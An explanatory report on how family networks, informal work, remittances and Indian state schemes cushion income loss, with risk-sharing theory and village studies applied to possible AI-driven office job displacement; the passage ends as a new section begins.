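# Informal Safety Nets and Resilience to Rapid AI-Driven Job Loss

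## How families, informal work and remittances protect people who lose income

An informal safety net is the support that people who lose income get from relatives, neighbours, migrants or informal work, rather than from the state or an insurer. In India and many other low- and middle-income countries, it serves much of the purpose that unemployment benefit serves in richer ones. Economists have mostly studied it as protection against illness and bad harvests. It is now relevant to AI as well, because AI can do some office work, and in many families one office salary supports several people.

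In this invented example, an accounts clerk in Pune lives with his wife and two children in a rented flat. The wages are national averages for 2025 from MoSPI's *Press Note on Periodic Labour Force Survey Annual Report, 2025* (2026), in which India's statistics ministry summarised its main labour survey. The clerk earns ₹24,217 a month, the average for a man in regular salaried work, until his employer lets him go. While he looks for another post, he takes day labour at ₹455 a day, which brings in ₹9,100 a month if he finds twenty days of work. His wife starts taking in sewing and adds ₹6,374 if she earns as much as the average self-employed woman, though that is probably too high for a beginner. They are still about ₹8,700 a month short of his old salary. His elder brother lends them ₹3,000 a month without interest and a cousin working in Dubai sends ₹5,000, which nearly closes the gap.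 If he never finds another salaried job, the family will give up the flat and move in with his parents.

The family is doing what economists call consumption smoothing, which means keeping spending steady when income falls, through gifts, loans, savings or extra work. The understanding between the clerk and his brother is an example of risk sharing, an explicit or customary arrangement in which those who do well support those who do badly.

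### What each support delivers

The brother belongs to the clerk's kinship network, the households linked by family, marriage or caste that give and lend to one another and help one another find work. Such a network can supply cash, meals, a room and job leads. Unemployed people in MoSPI's survey mostly looked for work by applying to employers or answering advertisements, and the next most common method was asking relatives and friends. A brother has an advantage over any insurer because he knows whether the clerk really lost his job and is really looking for another. But nobody can force him to lend, and his own means limit how much he can offer.

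Informal work is paid work or self-employment without a formal contract, social insurance or effective labour-law protection. Of the three supports, it is the one a family provides for itself through its own labour. It is easy to enter, since a person with a sewing machine or a handcart doesn't need an employer. But self-employed men earned an average of ₹17,914 a month in 2025, about three-quarters of what salaried men earned. Self-employed women earned barely a third of what salaried women did, no doubt partly because many of them work short hours. These averages cover people who have been in their trades for years, so they are a poor guide to what a laid-off clerk would earn in his first month.

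Day labour can be even worse. *How India Works Today* (State Bank of India Research, 2026) estimates that about a quarter of casual workers earn less than the statutory minimum wage, even when measured against 2022 rates. Women made up roughly a quarter of the casual workforce but 45 per cent of those underpaid.

Informal work also hides job loss from the statistics. India's headline unemployment rate was 3.1 per cent in 2025. That figure follows the "usual status" rule, under which anyone who did some economic activity for 30 days or more in the past year counts as a worker. The clerk could spend most of the year searching for a job and still count as employed because of his day labour. A low unemployment rate in India is therefore weak evidence that few people have lost good jobs.

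Remittances are the money migrants send to their families, from abroad or from another part of the same country. They can help in a crisis because the migrant works somewhere else. A migrant in Dubai keeps earning when business is bad in Pune. But the person who loses a job may also be the one sending remittances. If a clerk in Pune sends part of his salary to his parents in their village, they lose that money when he is dismissed.

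### Kinds of loss

How well any of this works depends on who else is losing income at the same time, and for how long.

Suppose the clerk breaks a leg and cannot work for six weeks, but his brother and neighbours are unhurt. This is an idiosyncratic shock, a loss that strikes one household while its neighbours are unaffected. If a flood instead shuts the shops, workshops and building sites of a whole district, his brother may be out of work too. Economists call this a correlated shock, a loss that strikes many members of a network or an economy at the same time.

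Whether a loan helps also depends on how long the loss of income lasts. When a workshop closes for a month to replace a burnt-out machine, its workers lose a month's pay, and a loan will see them through because they will soon have wages to repay it. A typist whose employer has moved to word processors has lost something more like a trade, so a loan only postpones the problem. The typist needs a different occupation, or relatives willing to keep giving with little prospect of repayment.

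A flood cuts the incomes of many households, but only for a time. A typist's loss of work might be lasting but affect only one household, if other offices in town still wanted typists. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the prospect of being hired, because a technology or an import now does the work. It can be both lasting and widespread, since employers in the same line of business tend to buy the same machines.

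### How large the supports are in India

There are several official-looking figures for the size of India's informal workforce, and they disagree mainly because they count different things.

The broadest measure of informal work is based on the terms of the job. Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026), which draws on the International Labour Organization (ILO), describes informal employment as jobs that lack basic social or legal protection and employment benefits. By the ILO's measure, 87 per cent of Indian workers were informal in 2025, according to Data for India's *How big is India's formal sector?*. That is closer to the average for low-income countries (89 per cent) than for India's own lower-middle-income group (83 per cent). Data for India also calculated the share from the official survey, counting workers as formal if they had at least two of three things: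 some social security benefit, paid leave, and a contract for more than a year. By that definition, about 90 per cent were informal in 2024, down from 94 per cent two decades earlier.

A narrower measure excludes farming and defines informal work by the type of enterprise. Business Standard's *35 years of liberalisation* (2026) reported from the same survey that about 73 per cent of non-farm workers in 2025 were in proprietary and partnership businesses, which the survey classes as informal.

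SBI Research puts informal employment at 80 to 90 per cent of India's workforce. That seems inconsistent with its state estimates, which range from 62 per cent in Haryana to 82 per cent in Punjab and could not average more than 80. The ILO's 87 per cent seems the best single figure for comparison with other countries, and "nearly nine in ten" is a fair summary for most purposes.

India had 616 million workers in 2025, by MoSPI's estimate. Some 56 per cent were self-employed, 20 per cent did casual labour and just under 24 per cent drew a regular wage or salary. Only 10 per cent of workers have formal jobs, so well over half of salaried workers are informal too. For most Indian workers, informal work is the job they already have and might lose. It serves as a safety net chiefly for the minority who have better jobs, including clerks.

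India's informal sector has been growing, though it is unclear whether it could take in many more people. Unincorporated businesses in manufacturing, trade and other services, which MoSPI surveys separately, employed 128.1 million people in 2025, some 7.5 million more than in 2023–24, as Outlook Money reported. Employment in such businesses rose 17 per cent in the year to July–September 2026, according to IANS's *India’s informal sector clocks 17 pc rise in employment in July-Sep* (2026). The article called the growth an all-time high, but MoSPI ran the first full survey only in 2021–22. Employment also rises both when a trader takes on two assistants because business is good and when a dismissed clerk opens a tea stall because he has no choice, and a headcount doesn't show which is happening.

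Remittances that cross a border are easier to measure. Punjabi Jagran's *ਦੇਸ਼ ਦੀ ਅਰਥਵਿਵਸਥਾ ਦੀ ਰੀੜ੍ਹ ਬਣੇ ਪ੍ਰਵਾਸੀ ਭਾਰਤੀ* (2026) reports that India received $150.7 billion in 2025 by the World Bank's count, more than four times its foreign direct investment of $35 billion. The UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development reached almost the same figure, up from $63 billion in 2016. India is the world's largest recipient, with about a fifth of the fund's global total of $728.6 billion, according to IANS's *Remittances to India rose 2.5 times in decade to USD 151 billion* (2026).

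These remittances equal roughly 3.6 per cent of GDP. This estimate is inferred from a Free Press Journal report that a current-account deficit of $25.2 billion in the 2025–26 financial year equalled 0.6 per cent of GDP, which puts GDP at around $4.2 trillion. Because the 0.6 is rounded, the true share could be anywhere between about 3.3 and 3.9 per cent.

The inflow was still rising in 2026. The Reserve Bank of India recorded $43.5 billion of personal transfers, mostly remittances, in January–March, up from $33.9 billion a year earlier. ThePrint reported that net transfers in April and May came to $29.6 billion, up from $20 billion.

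None of these totals includes money sent within India. If parents in a village live on a son's wage from Pune, the balance of payments does not record that money. The national share of 3.6 per cent is also a poor guide to any one family, which may get nothing from abroad or may live on money sent from there.

### What the state provides

Formal social protection means state or employer schemes such as unemployment insurance, pensions, public works and food rations. India has many such schemes, but few replace a lost wage.

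Unemployment insurance is the obvious instrument, but there seems to be no good current count of who has it. On social security, surveyors ask about health and maternity cover, pensions, provident funds (compulsory retirement savings) and gratuity (a lump sum that an employer pays to a departing worker). Data for India estimates that only about 10 per cent of workers had any of these benefits in 2024. A worker with none of them is unlikely to have unemployment insurance, so 10 per cent is probably a generous upper limit on the share who do.

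Food rations reach far more people. A ration card entitles a household to cheap or free grain, which keeps a family fed through a bad year but doesn't cover rent in a city like Pune.

The largest work guarantee covers only rural households. From 2005, India's Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act offered each of them up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. In December 2025 Parliament replaced it with a law usually called VB-G RAM G, which took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the government's press office in PIB's *Viksit Bharat* (2026), the new law raises the guarantee to 125 days of unskilled manual work per household. States can suspend the scheme for up to 60 days a year at sowing and harvest so that farmers can find labour, but households can still claim the full 125 days during the rest of the year.

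A household that applies for work under the scheme must get it within 15 days, according to PIB's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). If it doesn't, the state government owes it an unemployment allowance of at least a quarter of the scheme's wage for the first 30 days and at least half after that. The allowance is the closest thing to unemployment benefit that most rural workers can claim, but it compensates them for the state's failure to provide work, whether or not they have lost a job.

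The scheme pays little. Its average wage in the first three months was ₹283 a day, according to a government factsheet cited in IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). At that rate, a household that worked all 125 days would earn about ₹35,400 in a year, or about six weeks of the clerk's old salary. The factsheet also listed 108.8 million active workers and 316.9 million days of work by 24 September, an average of fewer than three days each. This is not a fair measure of the scheme's normal output, because many of those workers may not have asked for work and the period includes part of the farming season.

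For a shock that hits everyone at once, the change in financing may matter more than the extra 25 days. Under the old law, funding rose with demand for work. Under the new one, the central government uses a formula to set an allocation for each state, as the People's Archive of Rural India noted. If millions more people asked for work in the same year, central money would no longer rise automatically to meet them. Most states must now also provide 40 per cent of the money. Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, put the states' bill at ₹353 billion, four times what it had been. The central government's figures imply a higher bill of roughly ₹550 billion, since it has budgeted ₹957 billion and expects a total above ₹1.5 trillion. The central government can expand the work on offer in natural calamities or "extraordinary circumstances" if a state recommends it, but it is unclear whether mass displacement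 by a technology would qualify.

The main recent reform for city workers is a set of four labour codes that merged 29 central laws. Employers had complained that the old rules grew more burdensome as a firm hired more people, and a Supreme Court advocate told Business Standard that this gave firms a reason to stay small or hire through contractors. The codes recognise gig and platform workers in law for the first time and provide for a Social Security Fund for them and other unorganised workers. According to TaxGuru, a tax-advice site, the fund is meant to cover life and disability, health, and old age. Fixed-term workers can now earn gratuity after one year, while regular employees need five.

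The central government schemes already open to informal workers provide similar cover. The Indian School of Business's short article *India* (2025) lists life and accident insurance of ₹200,000 each, hospital cover, a maternity payment and contributory pensions. None of the listed schemes covers job loss. The article also describes e-Shram, a national register of unorganised workers that had enrolled 290 million people and had become, in the article's judgement, little more than a database.

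That leaves the clerk with his brother, his day labour and his cousin in Dubai. These may well be enough if he loses his job in an ordinary year, when his relatives keep theirs and other firms are still hiring clerks. Families and villages built these supports for scattered, mostly temporary losses. Would they still be enough if AI took many people's jobs at about the same time, perhaps including his brother's and cousin's, and those jobs did not come back?

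## What theory predicts when many people lose income at once

The economic theory of informal safety nets starts from an ideal case called full risk sharing, in which a group of households pools all its income every year and divides the total in fixed proportions. A household's spending then falls only when the group's total income falls. If the clerk in Pune lost his salary, his family would cut its spending by the same small percentage as every other family in the network.

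Households can share risk fully without spending equal amounts. A prosperous uncle can stay richer than his nephews, provided that everyone's spending rises and falls together. *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs* (Dubois, Jullien and Magnac, 2008) gives the underlying condition as Borch's rule, which says that the ratio of two households' marginal utilities stays the same whatever happens. Marginal utility is the satisfaction that one more rupee would bring, and it is higher in a hungry household than in a well-fed one. If the ratio between a clerk and his brother shifts when the clerk loses his job, they could have insured each other better.

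Economists usually test for full sharing with a regression, an equation fitted to survey data. Townsend's 1994 study of Indian villages, which found a good deal of sharing but not full sharing, is the model for most later ones. In terms of yearly changes, the equation is:

Δlog cᵢₜ = a + b Δlog Cₜ + g Δlog yᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

The left-hand side is roughly the percentage change in household i's consumption between last year and year t. Cₜ is the group's average consumption and yᵢₜ is the household's own income. The constant a captures any trend common to all the households, and e covers everything else, including survey errors. Under full sharing, b is 1 and g is 0, so a household's spending follows the group's average and its own income has no further effect. For a household with no help and no savings, g would be close to 1. A g of 0.2 would mean that a 10 per cent fall in a household's own income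 cuts its spending by 2 per cent, even if the group as a whole has lost nothing.

A g of zero indicates full risk sharing, but living standards can still fall. If a factory closure halves the combined income of a lane of workers' houses and the neighbours divide what remains in the usual proportions, everyone's consumption halves even though they share the risk fully.

### Why adding relatives soon stops helping

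Suppose n households have incomes that all have the same variance, s². Variance measures how widely an income swings around its average, and its square root, the standard deviation s, expresses that swing in rupees. The correlation between any two of the incomes is r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step.

The variance of the group's average income is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs². So:

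variance of average income = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As the group grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks but the first does not change. The table gives the standard deviation of average income as a multiple of s.

| Households in the group | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
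| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

If twenty households with unrelated incomes pool them, they remove more than three-quarters of the fluctuation in each household's income. If their incomes have a correlation of 0.5, pooling removes only about a quarter, and adding another eighty households would make almost no difference. The twenty households with correlated incomes are slightly less well protected than two households with unrelated incomes.

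The formula treats r as fixed, but in practice it depends on what causes the loss. If two brothers are both bookkeepers, illness strikes them separately, but bookkeeping software may put them both out of work at once. How well a network has coped with illness is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with displacement.

Average income doesn't show how much the households that still earn must give to those that don't. Suppose ten households each earn 100 and share equally. If one loses all its income, the other nine each give it 10, and all ten live on 90. If four lose all their income, the other six must each give up 40, and all ten live on 60.

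Now suppose that nobody will give more than 15. One loser still gets the full 90, because each of the nine givers needs to give only 10. With four losers, the six givers again give a total of 90, but it is split four ways, so each loser gets 22.5 while each giver keeps 85.

### Why anyone gives, and when they stop

The limit of 15 was arbitrary, but the theory of limited commitment explains why there should be a limit. Limited commitment means that nobody can force anyone else to help, so help lasts only while the giver is better off staying in the arrangement. *Reciprocity without Commitment* (Coate and Ravallion, 1993) models two self-interested households with independent incomes that deal with each other repeatedly. Each year the luckier household decides whether to hand over what custom requires. If it refuses, it saves money now but loses the other's help later.

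The standard model makes the punishment for refusal as harsh as the parties can make it by their own behaviour: nobody ever helps the refuser again. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, also allow for a direct penalty, such as pressure from neighbours or a scolding before the village council. In simplified notation, a household with income y will make a gift of T only if:

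u(y) − u(y − T) ≤ d × G + P

Here u is the satisfaction a household gets from a year's consumption, so the left-hand side is the satisfaction it gives up today. G is the advantage, from next year onwards, of belonging to the arrangement rather than managing alone. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight the household puts on next year relative to this one, and P is the penalty for refusing to give. This condition, which economists call a participation constraint, has to hold in every year and every circumstance in which custom requires a gift.

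*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) gives an example that fits two brothers. Exactly one of them earns 100 each year, and a coin toss decides which. Satisfaction is the square root of consumption, so 100 brings 10, 50 brings 7.07 and nothing brings zero. If they split the money every year and the discount factor, d, is 0.5, each gets a discounted total of 14.1. The brother who has just earned 100 could instead keep it and live alone from then on, with no further penalty. He would get 10 now and an average of 5 in each later year, for a discounted total of 15, so he keeps the money. Equal sharing holds only if d is at least 0.59.

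In this example, one brother always earns when the other doesn't. If a separate coin toss decided each brother's income, they would have the same luck in half of all years, and in those years they would have nothing useful to exchange. Equal sharing would then require a d of at least 0.74, or 0.85 if their incomes had a correlation of 0.5. Correlation therefore makes the brothers less willing to give, as well as less able to.

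A permanent loss of income puts even more strain on informal sharing. People with money give because they expect to be poor one day, when those they helped will be able to help them. *The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) models a group whose richer and poorer members change places with some probability each period. If that probability is zero, self-interested members never share, however patient they are, but if it is above zero, sufficiently patient members follow the group's sharing norm.

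By the same calculation, with d at 0.9, equal sharing between the two brothers lasts only if the one now earning has at least a 7.9 per cent chance each year of changing places with the other, or about once in thirteen years. If the chance is smaller, he will still give something, but less than half. A displaced clerk may be less likely than the poor brother to return the help. In the model, one person's income rises when the other's falls, but when software takes over a clerk's ledgers, none of his cousins need earn more, and he may never again have money to give.

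But Kocherlakota shows that riskier incomes can also make full sharing easier to sustain, because life outside the arrangement gets worse. A brother who suspects that he will lose his job next has good reason to stay on good terms with the family. But he must also believe that someone will still have money when he needs help, and the clerk probably won't.

### Loans that luck can cancel

In Coate and Ravallion's model, households make the same gift whenever the same circumstances recur, while Ligon and colleagues allowed today's gift to affect tomorrow's. In the best arrangement that voluntary help can support, the ratio of households' marginal utilities stays constant as long as every household is willing to remain. When a lucky household would otherwise leave, the ratio moves in its favour by just enough to keep it, and stays there until another household would otherwise leave. The lucky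 household gives now and gets a larger share later, much like a lender.

In a two-household example with no penalties, each household has a 10 per cent chance of losing half its income in every period. Full sharing is eventually sustainable if d is above 0.965, and there is no sharing if d is below 0.855. Between those values, a household that loses income alone receives help, then repays at a steady rate until one of the two again loses income alone. If that household is the lender, the roles reverse and the old debt disappears. If both lose income in the same period, neither gives new help, but the earlier borrower keeps repaying half the usual amount.

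*Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 1997), an earlier version of the work, shows how much repayment contributes. With d at 0.92, fixed gifts achieve only 9 per cent of the possible gain from sharing. Loans achieve 65 per cent if the lender forgives the debt when it is the borrower's turn to lend, and the best arrangement achieves 89 per cent. These loans are soft, with the borrower paying back ₹36 for every ₹100. The working paper also cites Udry's finding from northern Nigeria that borrowers who did well repaid 20.4 per cent more than they had borrowed, while those who did badly repaid 0.6 per cent less.

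When the borrower's loss is permanent, they can't repay from future wages, so the lender is again making a gift, and in this example gifts alone support very little. Borrowers can sometimes repay with property instead. Dubois and colleagues argue that villagers in Pakistan use land contracts this way, so that a household that has received a lot of help later accepts less favourable terms. A displaced clerk who rents a flat and owns no land could not repay help this way.

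Ligon and colleagues tested the theory on three villages in southern India, using six years of data on 34 to 36 households in each. They fed the households' actual incomes into several models and compared predicted with actual consumption. Limited commitment fit the data better than full sharing in all three villages, and the version with loans fit better than the version with fixed gifts. The version with loans could fully explain how consumption responded to changes in income, but it was worse at explaining which households consumed most, since richer households consumed less than it predicted.

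That is respectable support for the mechanism, but none of the villages had a severe drought in those six years, so it was not tested against a large loss common to everybody. The economists also left out saving by rescaling incomes to match total consumption, although recorded income in two of the villages was 1.6 to 2.9 times consumption. Dubois and colleagues' estimates from Pakistan suggest that the temptation to leave constrains sharing at least 15 per cent of the time.

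### Shame and affection

Everything so far assumes that people help others only because they expect something in return. Most families would object to that assumption, and the theory can relax it in two ways.

How much people share depends partly on the penalty P for breaking the arrangement. Ligon and colleagues give examples ranging from embarrassment in front of one's father to a mob breaking the offender's leg. If the penalty is large enough, people share fully even if they care nothing for the future. Small penalties can also have a large effect. In the two-household example, a penalty worth 5 per cent of the gain from full sharing raised the gain achieved by up to 30 percentage points, at discount factors close to where sharing would otherwise collapse. This is because the penalty supports some extra giving, which makes the arrangement more valuable to its members and so supports further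 giving.

That multiplier depends on future benefits, so it shrinks when the person who lost income cannot reciprocate. Suppose satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, d is 0.9 and the giver expects nothing back. A penalty just strong enough to make a household with 100 give 15 once would make it give only about 1.6 a year to a relative who never recovers, because giving the same amount every year reduces total satisfaction ten times as much as giving it once. If relatives could renew the penalty each year by shaming the household again, it would keep giving the full 15. Continued support therefore depends largely on whether a family keeps blaming a brother who stops paying in the third year or decides that he has done his share.

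Altruism also changes the result, and more deeply, because someone who cares about the clerk will help without being repaid. But each relative still gets less when more of them need help. Suppose a household has 100 and values a relative's satisfaction at a quarter of its own, with satisfaction again logarithmic. It will give 20 to one relative who has nothing. With four such relatives, it will give away 50 in total, but each will get only 12.5.

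Early evidence on why people help each other was mixed. Ligon and colleagues cite work by Foster and Rosenzweig, using Indian and Pakistani data, in which altruism eased the limits on sharing. They also cite a study of Philippine rice farmers by Lund and Fafchamps that found little sign of altruism. Altruism's role matters a lot when people are out of work for a long time, because affection and lasting shame would then be almost the only reasons for others to keep sending money.

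### How large a group can hold together

In the models above, a household that leaves must manage alone. *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) also allows several households to leave together. In any year, those that have done well could keep what they owe the rest and insure one another from then on. This threat is credible only if the breakaway group would itself hold together, so Genicot and Ray worked out which groups would do so, starting with single households and moving up to larger groups.

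Genicot and Ray's "Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements" (2003) proves that stable groups cannot grow beyond a certain size. Once a group is fairly big, extra members add little protection. In a very large group, the members whose incomes held up could therefore leave together and insure one another almost as well, so they would stay only if they had to give the others almost nothing.

Genicot and Ray's numerical example has ten people who each earn either 2 or 3, with a 40 per cent chance of the higher amount. If people could leave only one at a time, the ten could stay together and achieve 85 per cent of the gain from full sharing. Once subgroups can leave, only groups of two or three are stable. The ten then do best by forming three groups of three, with one person left over, and the average gain drops to 34 per cent. A modest rise in the need for insurance makes even a group of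 three unstable, because pairs become a better alternative. Greater danger can therefore split a group as well as bind it, which qualifies Kocherlakota's more hopeful result. The exact group sizes are very sensitive to the assumptions, but in the variations Genicot and Ray tried, the threat of subgroups leaving always removed a large part of the benefit.

Bold and Broer (2015), in *Risk-Sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, applied this idea to the same Indian survey. The usual model, in which only individuals can leave, predicts that household spending jumps when income rises and otherwise drifts slowly down. Actual spending is more symmetrical, and allowing subgroups to leave corrected this mismatch. The version that best matched both the amount of sharing and the symmetry of spending had groups of two to four households. Bold and Broer infer that economists should focus less on village-wide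 insurance and more on insurance among neighbours and kin.

The clerk may therefore have twenty relatives but only three or four households that would support him. If s is the standard deviation of one household's income, the standard deviation of the average across four households is 0.5s when their incomes are unrelated and 0.79s when the correlation is 0.5. Displacement also gives the households still earning an unusually strong reason to leave the sharing arrangement. After a lasting loss of office jobs, the six families still earning can expect to remain better off than the others, whereas nobody knows after a bad harvest who will do well the next year.

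State help can also weaken private sharing by making life outside the arrangement easier, a possibility Bold and Broer raise for income support. *Do Public Program Benefits Crowd Out Private Transfers in Developing Countries?* (2020), a review of the evidence, cites an estimate from the Philippines in which unemployment insurance displaced 91 per cent of private transfers. This is a serious objection to public benefits where families already cope, but a much weaker one when many people lose income together. If each of the four people who lost income gets only 22.5 from relatives, a public benefit of 60 leaves them far better off even if it displaces every rupee of family help.

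### What savings can and cannot do

A household can spend its savings without anyone else's consent, so limited commitment doesn't affect them directly. Savings are best suited to short losses. A household that loses 40 per cent of its income for six months needs savings worth a fifth of a year's income to keep its spending steady. If the loss is permanent, savings worth a year's income cover the gap for two and a half years, and a sensible household will start to cut back well before then.

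*Consumption Partial Insurance in the Presence of Tail Income Risk* (2023) finds that temporary income changes have no statistically significant effect on American households' consumption. Bad permanent changes do reduce it, and severe ones reduce it more than moderate ones. Poorer households with smaller reserves presumably find even temporary losses harder to absorb.

Savings also affect the network. Ligon and colleagues show that private savings can only help where households weren't sharing to begin with, but can end sharing that was barely sustainable, because a household with a full grain store has less to fear from being excluded. A common store that the village or its priest controls avoids this problem, since anyone who leaves the network loses access to it. In a widespread loss, however, everyone would want to draw on the store at the same time.

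### Correlation, permanence and speed

How much a loss strains a network depends on how many members it strikes together, how long it lasts and how fast it arrives. Speed matters because the number of people who need support at any moment depends on how quickly losses come and how long each person takes to recover. The example of the ten households shows how the three factors interact. Four households lose all their income at some point in four years, and no earner will give more than 15 a year. The figures are what each household without income has to live on.

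| How the four losses arrive | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a year, each lasting a year | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All in year 1, lasting a year | 22.5 | none out of work | none out of work | none out of work |
| One a year, all permanent | 90 | 60 | 35 | 22.5 |
| All in year 1, all permanent | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

When losses are brief and arrive one at a time, the network works almost perfectly. If all four come in the same year, it fails badly for that year only, and savings might cover much of the gap. Permanent losses lead to the same final result whether they are slow or sudden, but slow losses give people a few years to retrain, move, or steer their children into other work, any of which could change the later columns.

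The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the six earning households keep giving 15 every year to four families that may never repay them. Self-interest alone gives the earning households little reason to continue.

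## How well relatives and neighbours cover ordinary losses

When one household in a poor village loses income for a season and its neighbours don't, its spending usually falls by much less than its income. Economists have found this repeatedly by following the same families for years. The same surveys show who gets less help and what members give up to belong to a network, but researchers have measured little about the loss of a job.

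### Villages in southern India

*Risk and Insurance in Village India* (Townsend, 1994) tested for full sharing using 1975 to 1984 records of food and clothing consumption from about 40 households in each of three farming villages, Aurepalle, Shirapur and Kanzara. In the main estimates for total income and crop profits, a household that lost ₹100 cut its consumption by a median of ₹5 and at most ₹14. Consumption responded more to wages and to profits from crafts and livestock, with a median cut of ₹11 and a maximum of ₹50 per ₹100 lost. Townsend could reject full insurance statistically, but in practice the villages came fairly close to it.

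Villagers there could remove a lot of risk by pooling their incomes, because those incomes were only loosely related. Farmers grew different crops on different soils, and rain could fall on one part of Aurepalle and miss another. Even for a single crop, castor, the correlation between profits on black soil and profits on red soil was only 0.37. Villagers seem to have pooled risk mainly through loans and gifts, while selling animals or running down grain stores mattered less.

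Landless labourers had less protection than farmers, most clearly in Aurepalle, where they cut consumption by about ₹36 for every ₹100 of lost income and farmers cut theirs by ₹4. The gap was small in the other two villages, where labourers cut consumption by roughly ₹11 or ₹12 and farmers by ₹9.

Townsend also found that sickness and unemployment had little effect on consumption, but his data included hardly any unemployment. Men in Aurepalle had no recorded unemployment, men in Kanzara were unemployed for less than 1 per cent of their time, and Shirapur supplied only one usable observation. We can learn from his results how villagers coped with uneven farm incomes, but very little about how they would cope with losing a job.

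Fafchamps and Shrinivas (2024), in *Intertemporal Risk Pooling in Village Economies*, repeated the exercise with newer data from 30 Indian villages, covering 2010 to 2015. They estimate that a household cut its spending by ₹2 for every ₹100 it lost. Their draft calls this response statistically significant in one passage and indistinguishable from zero in another, but it is tiny either way. Their conclusion that protection has improved overstates the change, because they compare the ₹2 with Townsend's ₹14, which was the top of his range. Their comparison for food alone is fairer. Households cut food spending by ₹7 per ₹100 lost in the old villages and by ₹3.40 in the new ones.

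They also found that a village's total spending barely fell when its total income did, but they couldn't explain why. Villages held little cash or other liquid wealth, and gifts and loans from outside didn't fill the gap. Badly measured incomes could produce the same pattern, so the finding is weak evidence that a village can withstand a loss that affects everyone.

Fafchamps and Shrinivas avoid the phrase "risk sharing" for a related reason. A household's spending may hold steady because relatives helped, because it had savings, or because it found extra work, and tests like Townsend's can't show which. Finding out requires records of the actual gifts and loans.

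### How caste networks insure their members

*Networks and Misallocation* (Munshi and Rosenzweig, 2015) uses national surveys of rural India to study the sub-caste, or jati, the group within which nearly all Indians marry. A jati has thousands of households, with perhaps 30 in any village where it is present. Women usually move to another village when they marry, so families have relatives across a wide area who can help after a bad local harvest. Members hear about one another's troubles, and they can shun a family that refuses to help.

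In 1982, a quarter of rural households had given or received a gift or loan within their caste during the previous year, and in 1999 a fifth had. On average, households that gave contributed 5 to 7 per cent of their annual income, and those that received got 20 to 40 per cent of theirs, which suggests that several givers usually supported each recipient. This help replaces between two and five months' income, which would get a family through an illness or a failed crop, but a clerk who never worked again would need it every year.

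Caste members were most important as lenders in emergencies. They supplied 14 per cent of all rural borrowing by value in 1982, but 43 per cent of borrowing for contingencies such as illness and marriage. A fifth of their lending, by value, was free of interest and required no collateral. Banks, employers and moneylenders made almost no loans on those terms.

### Why insured men stay in the village

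This protection may keep rural men from moving to much better-paid work in cities. In 2004–05, Indian workers with less than primary education earned 47 per cent more in towns than in the countryside, or 27 per cent more after allowing for the cost of living. Despite this gap, few men moved permanently. In household surveys, the rural-to-urban migration rate for men was 5.3 per cent in India, compared with 13.9 per cent in Brazil.

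Munshi and Rosenzweig argue that men stay in their villages because their families would lose the caste's help if they left. The caste network cannot easily punish a man who lives in the city. His family also has another source of support, so its promise to help others becomes less believable. Nobody in the village can see what he earns, so his parents could claim to be poor while he sends them money. In the model, the network therefore excludes the whole household.

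Nearly every Indian village has caste networks, so Munshi and Rosenzweig could not compare households with and without them and compared households within the same caste instead. Because networks redistribute from richer members to poorer ones, richer households gain least from belonging and should be more willing to send a son away. Households with risky farm incomes should be more reluctant, since they gain most. The data fitted both predictions. A fall of one standard deviation in income risk doubled the migration rate from a base of 3.1 per cent.

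The result on risk is more persuasive, because without a network a family with an unreliable farm would have an extra reason to send someone to the city. But the survey did not follow incomes over time, so Munshi and Rosenzweig had to estimate them from land, soil, rainfall and occupation, using relationships they had measured in other villages. They also tested more directly whether a household's position in its caste affects its participation in the network, but they advise caution because the statistical instruments are weak.

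They then fitted the model to 100 castes in four southern states. In their simulation, if formal insurance halved the income risk borne by households with migrants, the share of households with a migrant would rise from 4 to 9 per cent. Wages had much less effect, as cutting the income gain from migration from 18 to 10 per cent lowered migration by only one percentage point. The model assumes that migrants' families lose all help from the network, and nobody has tested its predictions by offering such insurance to real households.

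A son who leaves his village for an office job in Pune raises his family's income, but if the argument is right, he may also weaken the family's claim on the caste members who stay behind. If he loses the job, his parents may have fewer people in the village to turn to.

### Relatives who find one another work

Some castes avoided this problem by moving to the city as a group. Members could then monitor one another and help newcomers find jobs, and over time particular castes came to specialize in particular occupations.

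Munshi and Rosenzweig surveyed parents of Maharashtrian children who had started school in Dadar, Mumbai, between 1982 and 2001. About 70 per cent of parents in blue-collar jobs had got a job referral from a member of their caste, compared with about 35 per cent of those in white-collar jobs (Munshi, *The persistence of caste in India*, Ideas for India, 2012).

People usually refer a cousin to an employer or trade they know themselves. A network that is good at finding work is therefore likely to include many people whose incomes depend on the same firms and skills. If a machine replaces the trade, their incomes will mostly fall together, and pooling helps least when that happens.

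The strength of the correlation is unknown. The Dadar survey covered one community in one part of Mumbai, and a referral rate doesn't measure how many of a person's relatives share his occupation. The lower referral rate for white-collar jobs is mildly reassuring for clerks, since it suggests that more of them found work through other channels and may have relatives in a wider mix of jobs.

Losing a shared trade can also weaken the network. Among the Maharashtrian families, marriage outside the caste began to rise substantially in the 1990s, as the old blue-collar job networks broke down. But a close-knit group can sometimes change trades together. Munshi describes a historically disadvantaged caste that moved from farming into industrial labour and then into exporting diamonds, within one generation, after a change in the world supply of rough stones in the late 1970s. That caste had a growing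 business to move into, and displaced workers can't count on having one.

### Help from further away

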